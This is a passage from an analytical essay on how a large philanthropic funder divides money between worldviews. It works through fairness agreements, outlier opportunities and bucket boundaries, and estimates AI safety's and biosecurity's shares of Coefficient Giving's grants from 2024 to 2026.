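| If the risk is high | $150 million | $50 million |
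| If the risk is low | $40 million | $160 million |
| Average good without the deal | 550 units | 20,000 lives |
| Average good with the deal | 770 units | 21,000 lives |

Long-termists give up money if the risk turns out to be low, since they can do little with it in that case. Near-termists accept a worse result if the risk is high in exchange for a better one if it is low, and they come out ahead on average. But near-termists have a reason to agree to the deal only while they don't know whether the risk is high or low. If they already know it is high, the deal costs them $50 million and gives them nothing in return.

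Open Philanthropy solved this by honouring deals that the two sides would have made earlier, when they knew less, which it called fairness agreements. Cotra gave 80,000 Hours the extreme example of a world where the greatest threat anyone could find was an asteroid with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone. It would seem unfair for long-termists to keep a third of the money in that world, because they would gladly have traded it beforehand for a larger share in more dangerous worlds.

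Somebody has to decide how much the imaginary negotiators knew, and the answer changes the deal. Cotra considered several starting points:

- At the start of the universe, long-termists would have traded away almost all their money in smaller universes for more in the largest ones. Ours could have been far larger, so they would now have very little.
- In the 1800s, when organised philanthropy was becoming a force, supporters of global health might have asked for more of their money in the 1960s, and the other two groups for more of theirs today.
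- Around 2010, the staff of GiveWell and the future Open Philanthropy had expectations of their own. If it later surprised them how cheaply they could help chickens, chickens should get more.

She liked the last option best, though her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that giving special weight to what a few staff members thought in 2010 was arbitrary. She suggested putting perhaps a quarter of the money under fairness agreements, with only part of that quarter following the deal from the start of the universe.

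These agreements have the weakness Sempere found in negotiated rates, which is that the split depends on a choice nobody can defend very well. Agreements about the future are easier to justify. Cotra suggested that the funder agree now to give long-termists more if AI risk turned out to be larger or easier to reduce than the funder currently believed. The two sides would still have to settle the terms, but they wouldn't have to guess what anyone would have said in 1800. Written thresholds would also provide the advance predictions Ngo wanted from borrowers.

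In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected fairness agreements to favour long-termists. If its views on transformative AI were right, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, and few other donors were trying. These views on AI supported a larger share for the whole long-termist budget, which also funded biosecurity.

### The exception for outliers

The second device, which Open Philanthropy called the "outlier opportunities" principle, applies to single opportunities. Under it, a funder that finds two worldviews highly plausible should accept a modest, ordinary loss by the standards of one to gain a huge and unusual amount of good by the standards of the other.

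In the funder's hypothetical example, it has $100 million to divide between cage-free campaigns and GiveWell's top charities. Each dollar for the campaigns improves 1,000 years of chicken life. At a weight of 0.5% of a human, that is worth

1,000 × 0.5% = 5 human years per dollar.

The top charities need $500 to improve one human year by as much, so the campaigns are 2,500 times as effective. Then someone finds a promising treatment for a rare disease, which would improve 2 million human years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar. That makes it 1,000 times as effective as the top charities but only 40% as effective as the campaigns. A funder would support the treatment under the outlier principle but not under the default approach.

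The trade is appealing because chickens lose 1% of what the $100 million would have done for them, while the $1 million helps people ten times as much as giving the whole $100 million to GiveWell's top charities would have.

Sempere found the principle inelegant and thought exchange rates between causes would work better, but they would serve a different purpose. Under a single rate, the treatment is the better choice only if a chicken's weight is below 0.2% of a human's, so a funder that used 0.5% would have to turn it down. Someone who still wants to fund the treatment at 0.5% is rejecting the single rate, at least for rare cases.

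Open Philanthropy admitted it was unclear how to apply the principle. It suggested that the first money spent under any worldview might count as an outlier, since that money pays for staff, a search for opportunities and the best grants. This is a very broad reading of the principle, because every worldview could then claim a minimum budget. Cotra's version was narrower. She would compare a new opportunity with everything the funder had seen in that field since it began.

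### Whether AI could be a party

Wiblin raised a problem with judging opportunities by a worldview's own standards. Someone who considers helping one person a fantastic success will have such successes all the time, and could keep asking for more money. Cotra replied that a worldview can't be included in these deals until it has passed the test that ruled out "charity begins at home".

Concern about AI risk and concern about engineered pathogens both pass that test easily, but that doesn't make them separate parties to a trade. Under the agreement that Cotra proposed, long-termists in general would get more money if there were bad news about AI, so AI risk is one of the facts that determine how much they get. If AI and biosecurity had separate budgets, and the managers of both wanted to reduce extinction risk, their trades would only reproduce what a joint budget does.

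Ngo's example treats AI differently, since he spoke of an "AI risk worldview" that might be entirely wrong. In that case, the parties differ in whose reasoning they trust. Donors who accept the case for biosecurity but distrust the case for AI would then have their own interests to protect, and could reasonably ask for a separate deal. They might agree to give up part of a biosecurity budget if AI systems passed certain tests of dangerous capabilities by a set date, and to receive money if the systems didn't.

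Such a deal costs the other budgets nothing, because the AI and biosecurity sides only exchange money with each other. Bonuses for surprising news, however, would come out of the other budgets. Suppose any party that faces an unexpectedly large threat receives an extra 5% of the funder's money, and researchers discover that AI makes biological weapons much easier to build. A single long-termist party would receive 5%, but separate AI and biosecurity parties could each claim 5% for the same discovery, so the health and animal budgets would lose twice as much.

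## How redrawing the boundaries changes AI's share

Where the boundaries fall affects AI's funding through two numbers, the size of each bucket and the fraction of it that goes to AI. Multiplying the two for each bucket and adding up the results gives AI's effective share of all the money:

AI's effective share = (size of bucket 1 × AI's fraction of it) + (size of bucket 2 × AI's fraction of it) + …

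The sizes are fractions of the funder's whole budget. The sum includes AI work funded from any bucket, such as AI research funded from a health budget.

Suppose, as an invented baseline, that a funder has three equal buckets, for catastrophic risks, people and animals. AI takes 75% of the catastrophic-risk bucket and biosecurity takes the other 25%. The other two buckets pay for no AI work. AI's effective share is then

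(⅓ × 75%) + (⅓ × 0) + (⅓ × 0) = 25%,

and biosecurity's is 8.3%.

### Six changes to the invented budget

| Change | AI | Biosecurity | People | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 25% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| AI and biosecurity become two of four equal buckets | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| AI and biosecurity each get half of the catastrophic-risk third | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
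| The two long-termist worldviews get separate equal buckets | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Chappell's three buckets, with biosecurity moved out of long shots | Up to 33.3% | Shares a third with people | Shares a third with biosecurity | 33.3% |
| Scientific progress becomes a fourth equal bucket | 18.8% | 6.3% | 25% | 25% |
| Division by credence, with the catastrophic-risk view split in two | 25% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

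If the funder gives AI and biosecurity separate buckets, each equal to those for people and animals, AI's funding stays the same and biosecurity's triples, with the extra money coming from people and animals. If the funder instead keeps AI and biosecurity's combined third of the budget and splits it evenly, funding for people and animals stays the same, and a third of AI's money moves to biosecurity.

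AI's share would grow most if long-termism were split into its human-centric and animal-inclusive versions. Open Philanthropy merged the two in 2018 because they favoured nearly the same grants. If each had its own equal bucket and spent 75% of it on AI, the two would hold half the budget and AI would get 37.5% of the total. Its share would rise by half, even though the split has nothing to do with how dangerous anyone thinks AI is.

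Under Chappell's scheme, AI could get the whole bucket for long shots, but only if no other speculative work competed for it. Biosecurity would share a bucket with global health and would need a quarter of it to keep its original 8.3%.

The funder has added scientific progress to its list of worldviews. If it divided its budget equally among worldviews, the addition would cut AI's share by a quarter.

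If the funder divides its budget by credence, AI and biosecurity together still receive a third. AI's share stays at 25% only if the funder also splits its credence between the two 75 to 25. If it gave them equal credence, AI's share would fall to 16.7%, the same as when the third is split equally between them.

AI's share in the table ranges from 16.7% to 37.5%, or from $167 million to $375 million of a $1 billion budget.

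### When a separate bucket helps AI

AI breaks even in the second row of the table because of the 75% in the baseline. Suppose there are *n* equal buckets and AI takes a fraction *f* of one of them, so that it gets *f*/*n* of the money. If AI moves into a bucket of its own, there are *n* + 1 buckets and AI gets 1/(*n* + 1). It gains only if

1/(*n* + 1) > *f*/*n*, which means *f* < *n*/(*n* + 1).

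If a budget is split equally among three buckets, moving AI into a new fourth bucket of equal size increases its funding only if AI now receives less than 75% of the bucket it shares with biosecurity. The threshold is 67% when starting with two buckets, 80% with four and 91% with ten.

The same rule applies to biosecurity. If there are three buckets at the start, splitting the shared one gives both causes more money when AI's share of it is between 25% and 75%. If they share it equally, for example, each goes from 16.7% of all the money to 25%, and the increase again comes from the buckets for people and animals.

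So the smaller cause in a shared bucket has the most to gain from a split, while the dominant cause may lose money by leaving. If each bucket received an equal share, biosecurity staff would have a financial reason to call their cause a separate worldview, and AI staff might have a reason to object.

Further splits lower the threshold that *f* must stay below for AI to gain. If the funder splits the shared bucket into *k* separate buckets, one per cause, AI gains only if *f* is less than *n*/(*n* + *k* − 1). Giving nuclear war its own bucket alongside AI and biosecurity lowers the threshold from 75% to 60%. In the baseline, AI's share would then fall from 25% to 20%.

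### What AI and biosecurity received

Emily Oehlsen, now president of Coefficient Giving, gave yearly figures for both causes in the organisation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The AI column covers technical safety research, security and field-building. The totals for all causes come from other statements by the funder, and the percentages are calculated from the amounts.

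| Year | AI | Biosecurity | All causes | AI's part of the two | AI's share of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | About $650 million | 85% | About 26% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | Over $1 billion | 84% | About 35% |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by about September | Over $2 billion | 82–87% | A little under half |

Coefficient Giving's 2024 total is estimated at about $650 million from two sets of figures. Coefficient Giving reported that its giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion, which puts 2024 at no more than about $670 million. It also more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million, so those donors gave just under $100 million in 2024. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put this outside money at about 15% of the year's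 total, which implies a total of about $650 million.

The total for 2026 is less certain. Smith reported that the funder was on track to give $2 billion, but the $1 billion promised to GiveWell's recommendations, the $1 billion for AI and the $150 million for biosecurity add up to $2.15 billion, before any money for animals, housing or science. If the funder counts all of the GiveWell money in 2026, AI's share is probably a little under half.

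In 2018 the funder expected to put at least half of all its capital into long-termist buckets. AI and biosecurity together received about 30% of its giving in 2024 and 42% in 2025, and they should receive slightly more than half in 2026. The 2018 expectation covered all the money the funder would ever have, so the funder could have given less than half in some years and still met that expectation.

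AI now receives about 85% of the money that goes to the two causes, so giving it a separate bucket would reduce its funding. In the hypothetical budget with three equal buckets, the split would lower AI's share from 28% to 25%. AI would gain only if the budget already had at least six equal buckets.

With an equal quarter of the 2025 budget, biosecurity would have received about $250 million, nearly four times what it got. It might have been able to use the money. Coefficient Giving's updates report that Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity team, has argued that protective equipment, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could remove most existential biological risk if people used them everywhere. Equipping whole populations could cost far more than research grants do.

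The ratio of AI to biosecurity spending hardly changed from 2024 to 2025, although spending on each roughly doubled. Applying a single funding bar to both causes could produce this pattern. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, each doubling of spending on a cause cuts risk by the same further amount, so the best split between the causes doesn't depend on the size of the budget. A ratio of about 5.5 to 1 would then mean that doubling AI spending was worth about 5.5 times as much as doubling biosecurity spending. But two teams with separate budgets would show the same pattern if the donors had told both to grow quickly, so we can't tell from these figures whether the causes compete for money.

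The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn finances, gives an even larger share of its money to AI. It gave about $34 million in 2025. AI received 86% of that and biosecurity 7%, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

AI and biosecurity stayed in the same group, but AI's share of Coefficient Giving's money rose from about a quarter to nearly half in two years, a larger change than any in the invented budget.

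AI also gained while other causes were growing. Coefficient Giving expected nearly every fund's budget to grow in 2026. When the total doubles, a cause can receive more money even if its share falls. If AI's share had fallen to 25% of $2.15 billion in 2026, it would have received about $540 million, over 50% more than in 2025.

### Earlier years and large commitments

Most figures for earlier years come from outsiders who categorized Open Philanthropy's public grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an online post updated in January 2025, estimated that about $336 million of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had given since 2017, or 12%, went to AI safety. The 2023 figure was about $46 million, or about 6% of the over $750 million it gave that year.

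Oehlsen's $168 million for 2024 covers more kinds of work than an outsider would find under the AI label, so we can't conclude that AI's share quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Technical safety research alone received $46 million in 2024, almost exactly the outside estimate for all AI safety work in 2023.

Yearly figures also fluctuate because the funder often commits several years of money at once. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an $11 million grant in 2021 that was to last five years. The commitments are now much larger. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress; and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety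 laboratory. AI's share of commitments in 2026 is therefore probably higher than its share of what grantees will spend that year.

*Historical EA funding data* (2025) made a quick comparison with roughly the previous five years and found that funding for AI had risen while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about level. It concluded that the money for AI's growth was new or had come from causes such as global health. A reader doubted this because several well-known groups working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk. The author replied that the comparison used only Open Philanthropy's grants and categories. The comparison also relied on a database that was missing perhaps half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, so it is weak evidence of where the money came from.

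### Which grants count as AI

AI's share in 2025 depends heavily on what the count includes:

| What counts as AI work | Amount in 2025 | Share of about $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $157 million | 16% |
| Technical safety research, security and field-building | $351 million | 35% |
| All public grants from the AI fund and GCR Opportunities | About $400 million | 40% |

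The last figure comes from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest that added the two funds together. The total includes GCR Opportunities grants that have little to do with AI, such as some support for effective altruism, and leaves out any grants the funder hasn't published. It may also include AI policy grants, which the funder doesn't mention when describing its $351 million.

GCR Opportunities strongly affects AI's share because it is large and pays for a lot of AI safety training. Coefficient Giving puts the fund's total at over $400 million across more than 250 grants. The biosecurity fund had given over $260 million by March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the funder's page. Moving GCR Opportunities from one category to another can therefore change AI's share more than leaving out biosecurity.

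Counting only grants labeled for AI risk can leave out much of the AI funding. One page of Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists 20 grants from June 2025. Thirteen of them, worth $29.2 million, are labeled for AI risk. Another three, worth $26.8 million, are labeled "Global Catastrophic Risks", but they went to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, to AI safety bootcamps, and to a group that advises people on careers in AI safety. Counting only the AI label would therefore miss nearly half of the AI funding on that page. Most of the missing money is the $25.6 million grant to BlueDot, so other months may look quite different.

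Open Philanthropy also filed smaller AI grants under capacity building. These included $2.3 million for two fellowship programmes on AI risk, $1 million for ARENA, which trains engineers to work on AI alignment, and $27,000 for a paper on how quickly AI might advance.

A separate fund for field-building can give AI money from two places. Suppose that AI, biosecurity, GCR Opportunities, people and animals each had an equal fifth of the budget, and that 80% of GCR Opportunities went to AI training. AI's effective share would be

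20% + (20% × 80%) = 36%,

although the bucket named after AI held only 20%.

The health side now pays for some AI work too. In 2026 the funder invited proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, and expected to spend $10–30 million on them. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity*, a notice to its researchers, lists topics such as how poor countries can adapt if AI disrupts their labour markets, and how global health priorities should change. Giving all the money in 2026 would add 0.5–1.4 percentage points to AI's share.

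That call excludes projects to build AI tools for particular health problems, and it makes sense for the count to exclude them too. The funder's science grants have supported David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for using AI to design proteins. His work uses AI, but it is meant to produce vaccines and treatments. If every project that used AI counted as AI work, AI's share would rise as the tools spread, even if the funder's priorities stayed the same.

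The choice of count can also determine whether a separate bucket would bring more money or less. On the middle count, AI receives 84% of the money for AI and biosecurity, and would lose money by getting its own equal bucket when there are three. Technical safety research receives only 38% of the same money, so it would gain a lot from its own bucket.

### What the funding bar does to a larger budget

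A new boundary changes how much a cause may spend, but staff still have to find grants that clear the bar. Suppose a funder with $1 billion redraws its buckets so that AI's budget rises from $250 million to $375 million. If only $300 million of AI grants clear the bar, the other $75 million goes into savings. AI then receives $300 million of the $925 million spent, or 32%, instead of 37.5%. The funder could close the gap by lowering the bar, but it would then be paying for weaker grants.

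The reallocation of 2022 and 2023 shows how much these limits matter. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year and tentatively planned $500 million for each of the next two, according to *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*. Its available assets fell by about half in 2022, largely because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost value. In response, Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its bar for health grants and cut its yearly support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million, the same as in 2020. By early 2024 its assets had recovered about half of the loss.

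FTX's charitable fund had supported many of the same catastrophic-risk groups as Open Philanthropy. When FTX collapsed, good projects suddenly needed money, so Open Philanthropy's next dollar could do more good. But Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid the extravagance of the FTX years, so it raised its standard for making grants.

Open Philanthropy's grant for Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford, would not have cleared the later, higher bar. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the venue as a place for workshops and conferences on catastrophic risks, when FTX's promises made money seem plentiful. People used it for events, but the funder asked the charity that owned it to sell. Berger thought that a grant falling below a new bar was not in itself a serious mistake. He argued that if a funder's expected money drops by half and none of its old grants look weak, it wasn't spending fast enough before.

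In late 2022, the staff began a review of the two portfolios. They concluded that the year's events strengthened the case for giving more to catastrophic risks, if the grants were good enough. The funder planned to double this spending while keeping its higher bar. At first it mostly hired people, and its grants in the area did not grow much in 2023.

Staffing limited AI spending in 2024 as well. Berger thought the funder had been too slow to expand technical safety research that year. He blamed difficulty hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, and said the organisation had been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful. In early 2025 the funder invited proposals and planned to spend at least $40 million within months. It ended the year with over 200 technical safety grants, and none of this required a larger bucket for AI.

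The growth since then has far exceeded the plan. Funding for AI and biosecurity together more than doubled from $198 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025, and is on track for well over $1.15 billion in 2026. In March 2026 the funder, Coefficient Giving, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because it would rather build organisations that could grow later, but about six months afterwards it expected AI giving to nearly triple.

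The bar for catastrophic risks is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much of this growth came from better opportunities and how much from a lower bar. Oehlsen wrote that her teams would keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. The teams had also sped up decisions, and most grants now need only one approver besides the grantmaker who investigates. She named staff time as the main limit on doing more. If she is right, enlarging AI's bucket would change little until the organisation hired more grantmakers.

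### How fast the money can move

In 2018, the funder intended to change its budget for GiveWell's recommendations gradually, but the changes have been abrupt. The recommendations received $300 million in 2021 and $87 million in 2024. GiveWell announced $175 million for 2026, which later increased to $1 billion.

Oehlsen argued for speed because organisations take time to hire and expand, so money grantees receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. But early growth also makes a later cut more harmful, because a group that has tripled its staff can't easily shrink again.

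Long commitments also fix part of AI's share in advance. If the funder moved AI into a smaller bucket in 2027, it would still owe Epoch AI and Redwood Research the rest of their grants. For a year or two, the new boundary would mainly affect new grants.

### Donors who choose their own funds

The calculations so far assume that one funder divides one pool of money. Berger warned in 2025 that this was becoming a poor description of Coefficient Giving. Its donors restrict their money to the different causes they care about, so the overall mix of grants no longer simply follows what its leadership would recommend. For example, the Lead Exposure Action Fund has raised $104 million from the Gates Foundation, Good Ventures and others to fight lead poisoning. Coefficient Giving can't spend that money on AI, wherever it draws the boundaries between worldviews.

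Suppose donors reserve a fraction *e* of all the money for causes they choose. AI's share becomes

(1 − *e*) × (AI's share of the unrestricted money) + *e* × (AI's share of the restricted money).

In the invented budget, giving the two long-termist worldviews separate buckets raises AI's share by 12.5 percentage points. If donors restrict a fifth of the money, roughly the proportion that came from outside Good Ventures in 2025, the same change adds 10 points. If they restrict half, it adds about 6.

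The donors' own choices can matter more. Suppose AI again gets 25% of the unrestricted money, and donors restrict a fifth of the total. AI's share of the total is then 40% if they all choose AI and 20% if none of them do.

Restricted money also makes the real figures harder to interpret. Other donors supplied over $200 million of the money the funder directed in 2025, and Good Ventures supplied the remaining $800 million or so. If none of the other donors' money went to AI, AI took about 44% of Good Ventures' money, compared with 35% of the total. Good Ventures' database generally leaves out other donors' grants, so it would show a different share from a list of everything the organisation recommends.

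Good Ventures could also undo other donors' choices without intending to. If an outside donor adds $50 million to the fight against lead poisoning, and Good Ventures then moves $50 million of its own money from lead work to AI, the outside donor has in effect paid for AI work. Berger acknowledged the problem in 2025 and said the organisation had no clear principles for handling it yet, beyond being open with donors about the risks and any safeguards.

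AI's share also depends on whether we count money that never passes through Coefficient Giving. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives rough estimates for other funders of AI safety, which together suggest growth from about $150 million in 2025 to nearly $800 million in 2026. The largest of these funders are Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Much more money may follow from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Smith reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

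In theory, outside money for AI should shift a shared budget towards biosecurity. Suppose a funder has a catastrophic-risk budget of $400 million, and the best division of the money from all donors is three to one in favour of AI. With no other donors, the funder gives $300 million to AI and $100 million to biosecurity. If other donors then add $200 million for AI, the total rises to $600 million, and the best division is $450 million for AI and $150 million for biosecurity. The funder should now give $250 million to AI and $150 million to biosecurity. AI's share of the catastrophic-risk budget falls from 75% to 62.5%, and its share of the three-bucket budget falls from 25% to about 21%. With a separate AI bucket, the funder would keep spending $300 million on AI, although the last $50 million would do more good in biosecurity.

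The expectation of new donors has so far helped increase Coefficient Giving's AI spending. Oehlsen prefers to fund organisations' growth now so that more of them are ready to use the new money well when it arrives. This is reasonable if the money comes, but if it doesn't, the field will depend on Coefficient Giving for a larger budget than the funder had planned to provide.

### The review promised for 2026

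In early 2024, Open Philanthropy expected to revisit the split between its two main portfolios before the end of 2026. By about September 2026, Coefficient Giving had reported large grants and new funds but no new overall split. These included $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with GiveWell.

The division has changed anyway, through decisions about particular causes. In March 2025 Berger said it was an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster on AI. Eighteen months later the organisation was on track to commit about six times as much to AI as it had in 2024. The donors' views had also changed. Tuna told Stanford PACS that her heart had long been in global health, and that she had not fully shared her colleagues' urgency about AI until she had watched the technology advance year after year. She said she felt no less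 urgency about health.

Commitments for later years will limit what a review can change. The funder has promised $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028, or $1.75 billion a year if it spreads the money evenly. If AI giving stayed at $1 billion a year, AI's share would be at most

$1 billion ÷ ($1 billion + $1.75 billion) = 36%,

and less once animals, biosecurity and science received anything. To keep AI near half, the funder would have to commit more than $1.75 billion a year to it.
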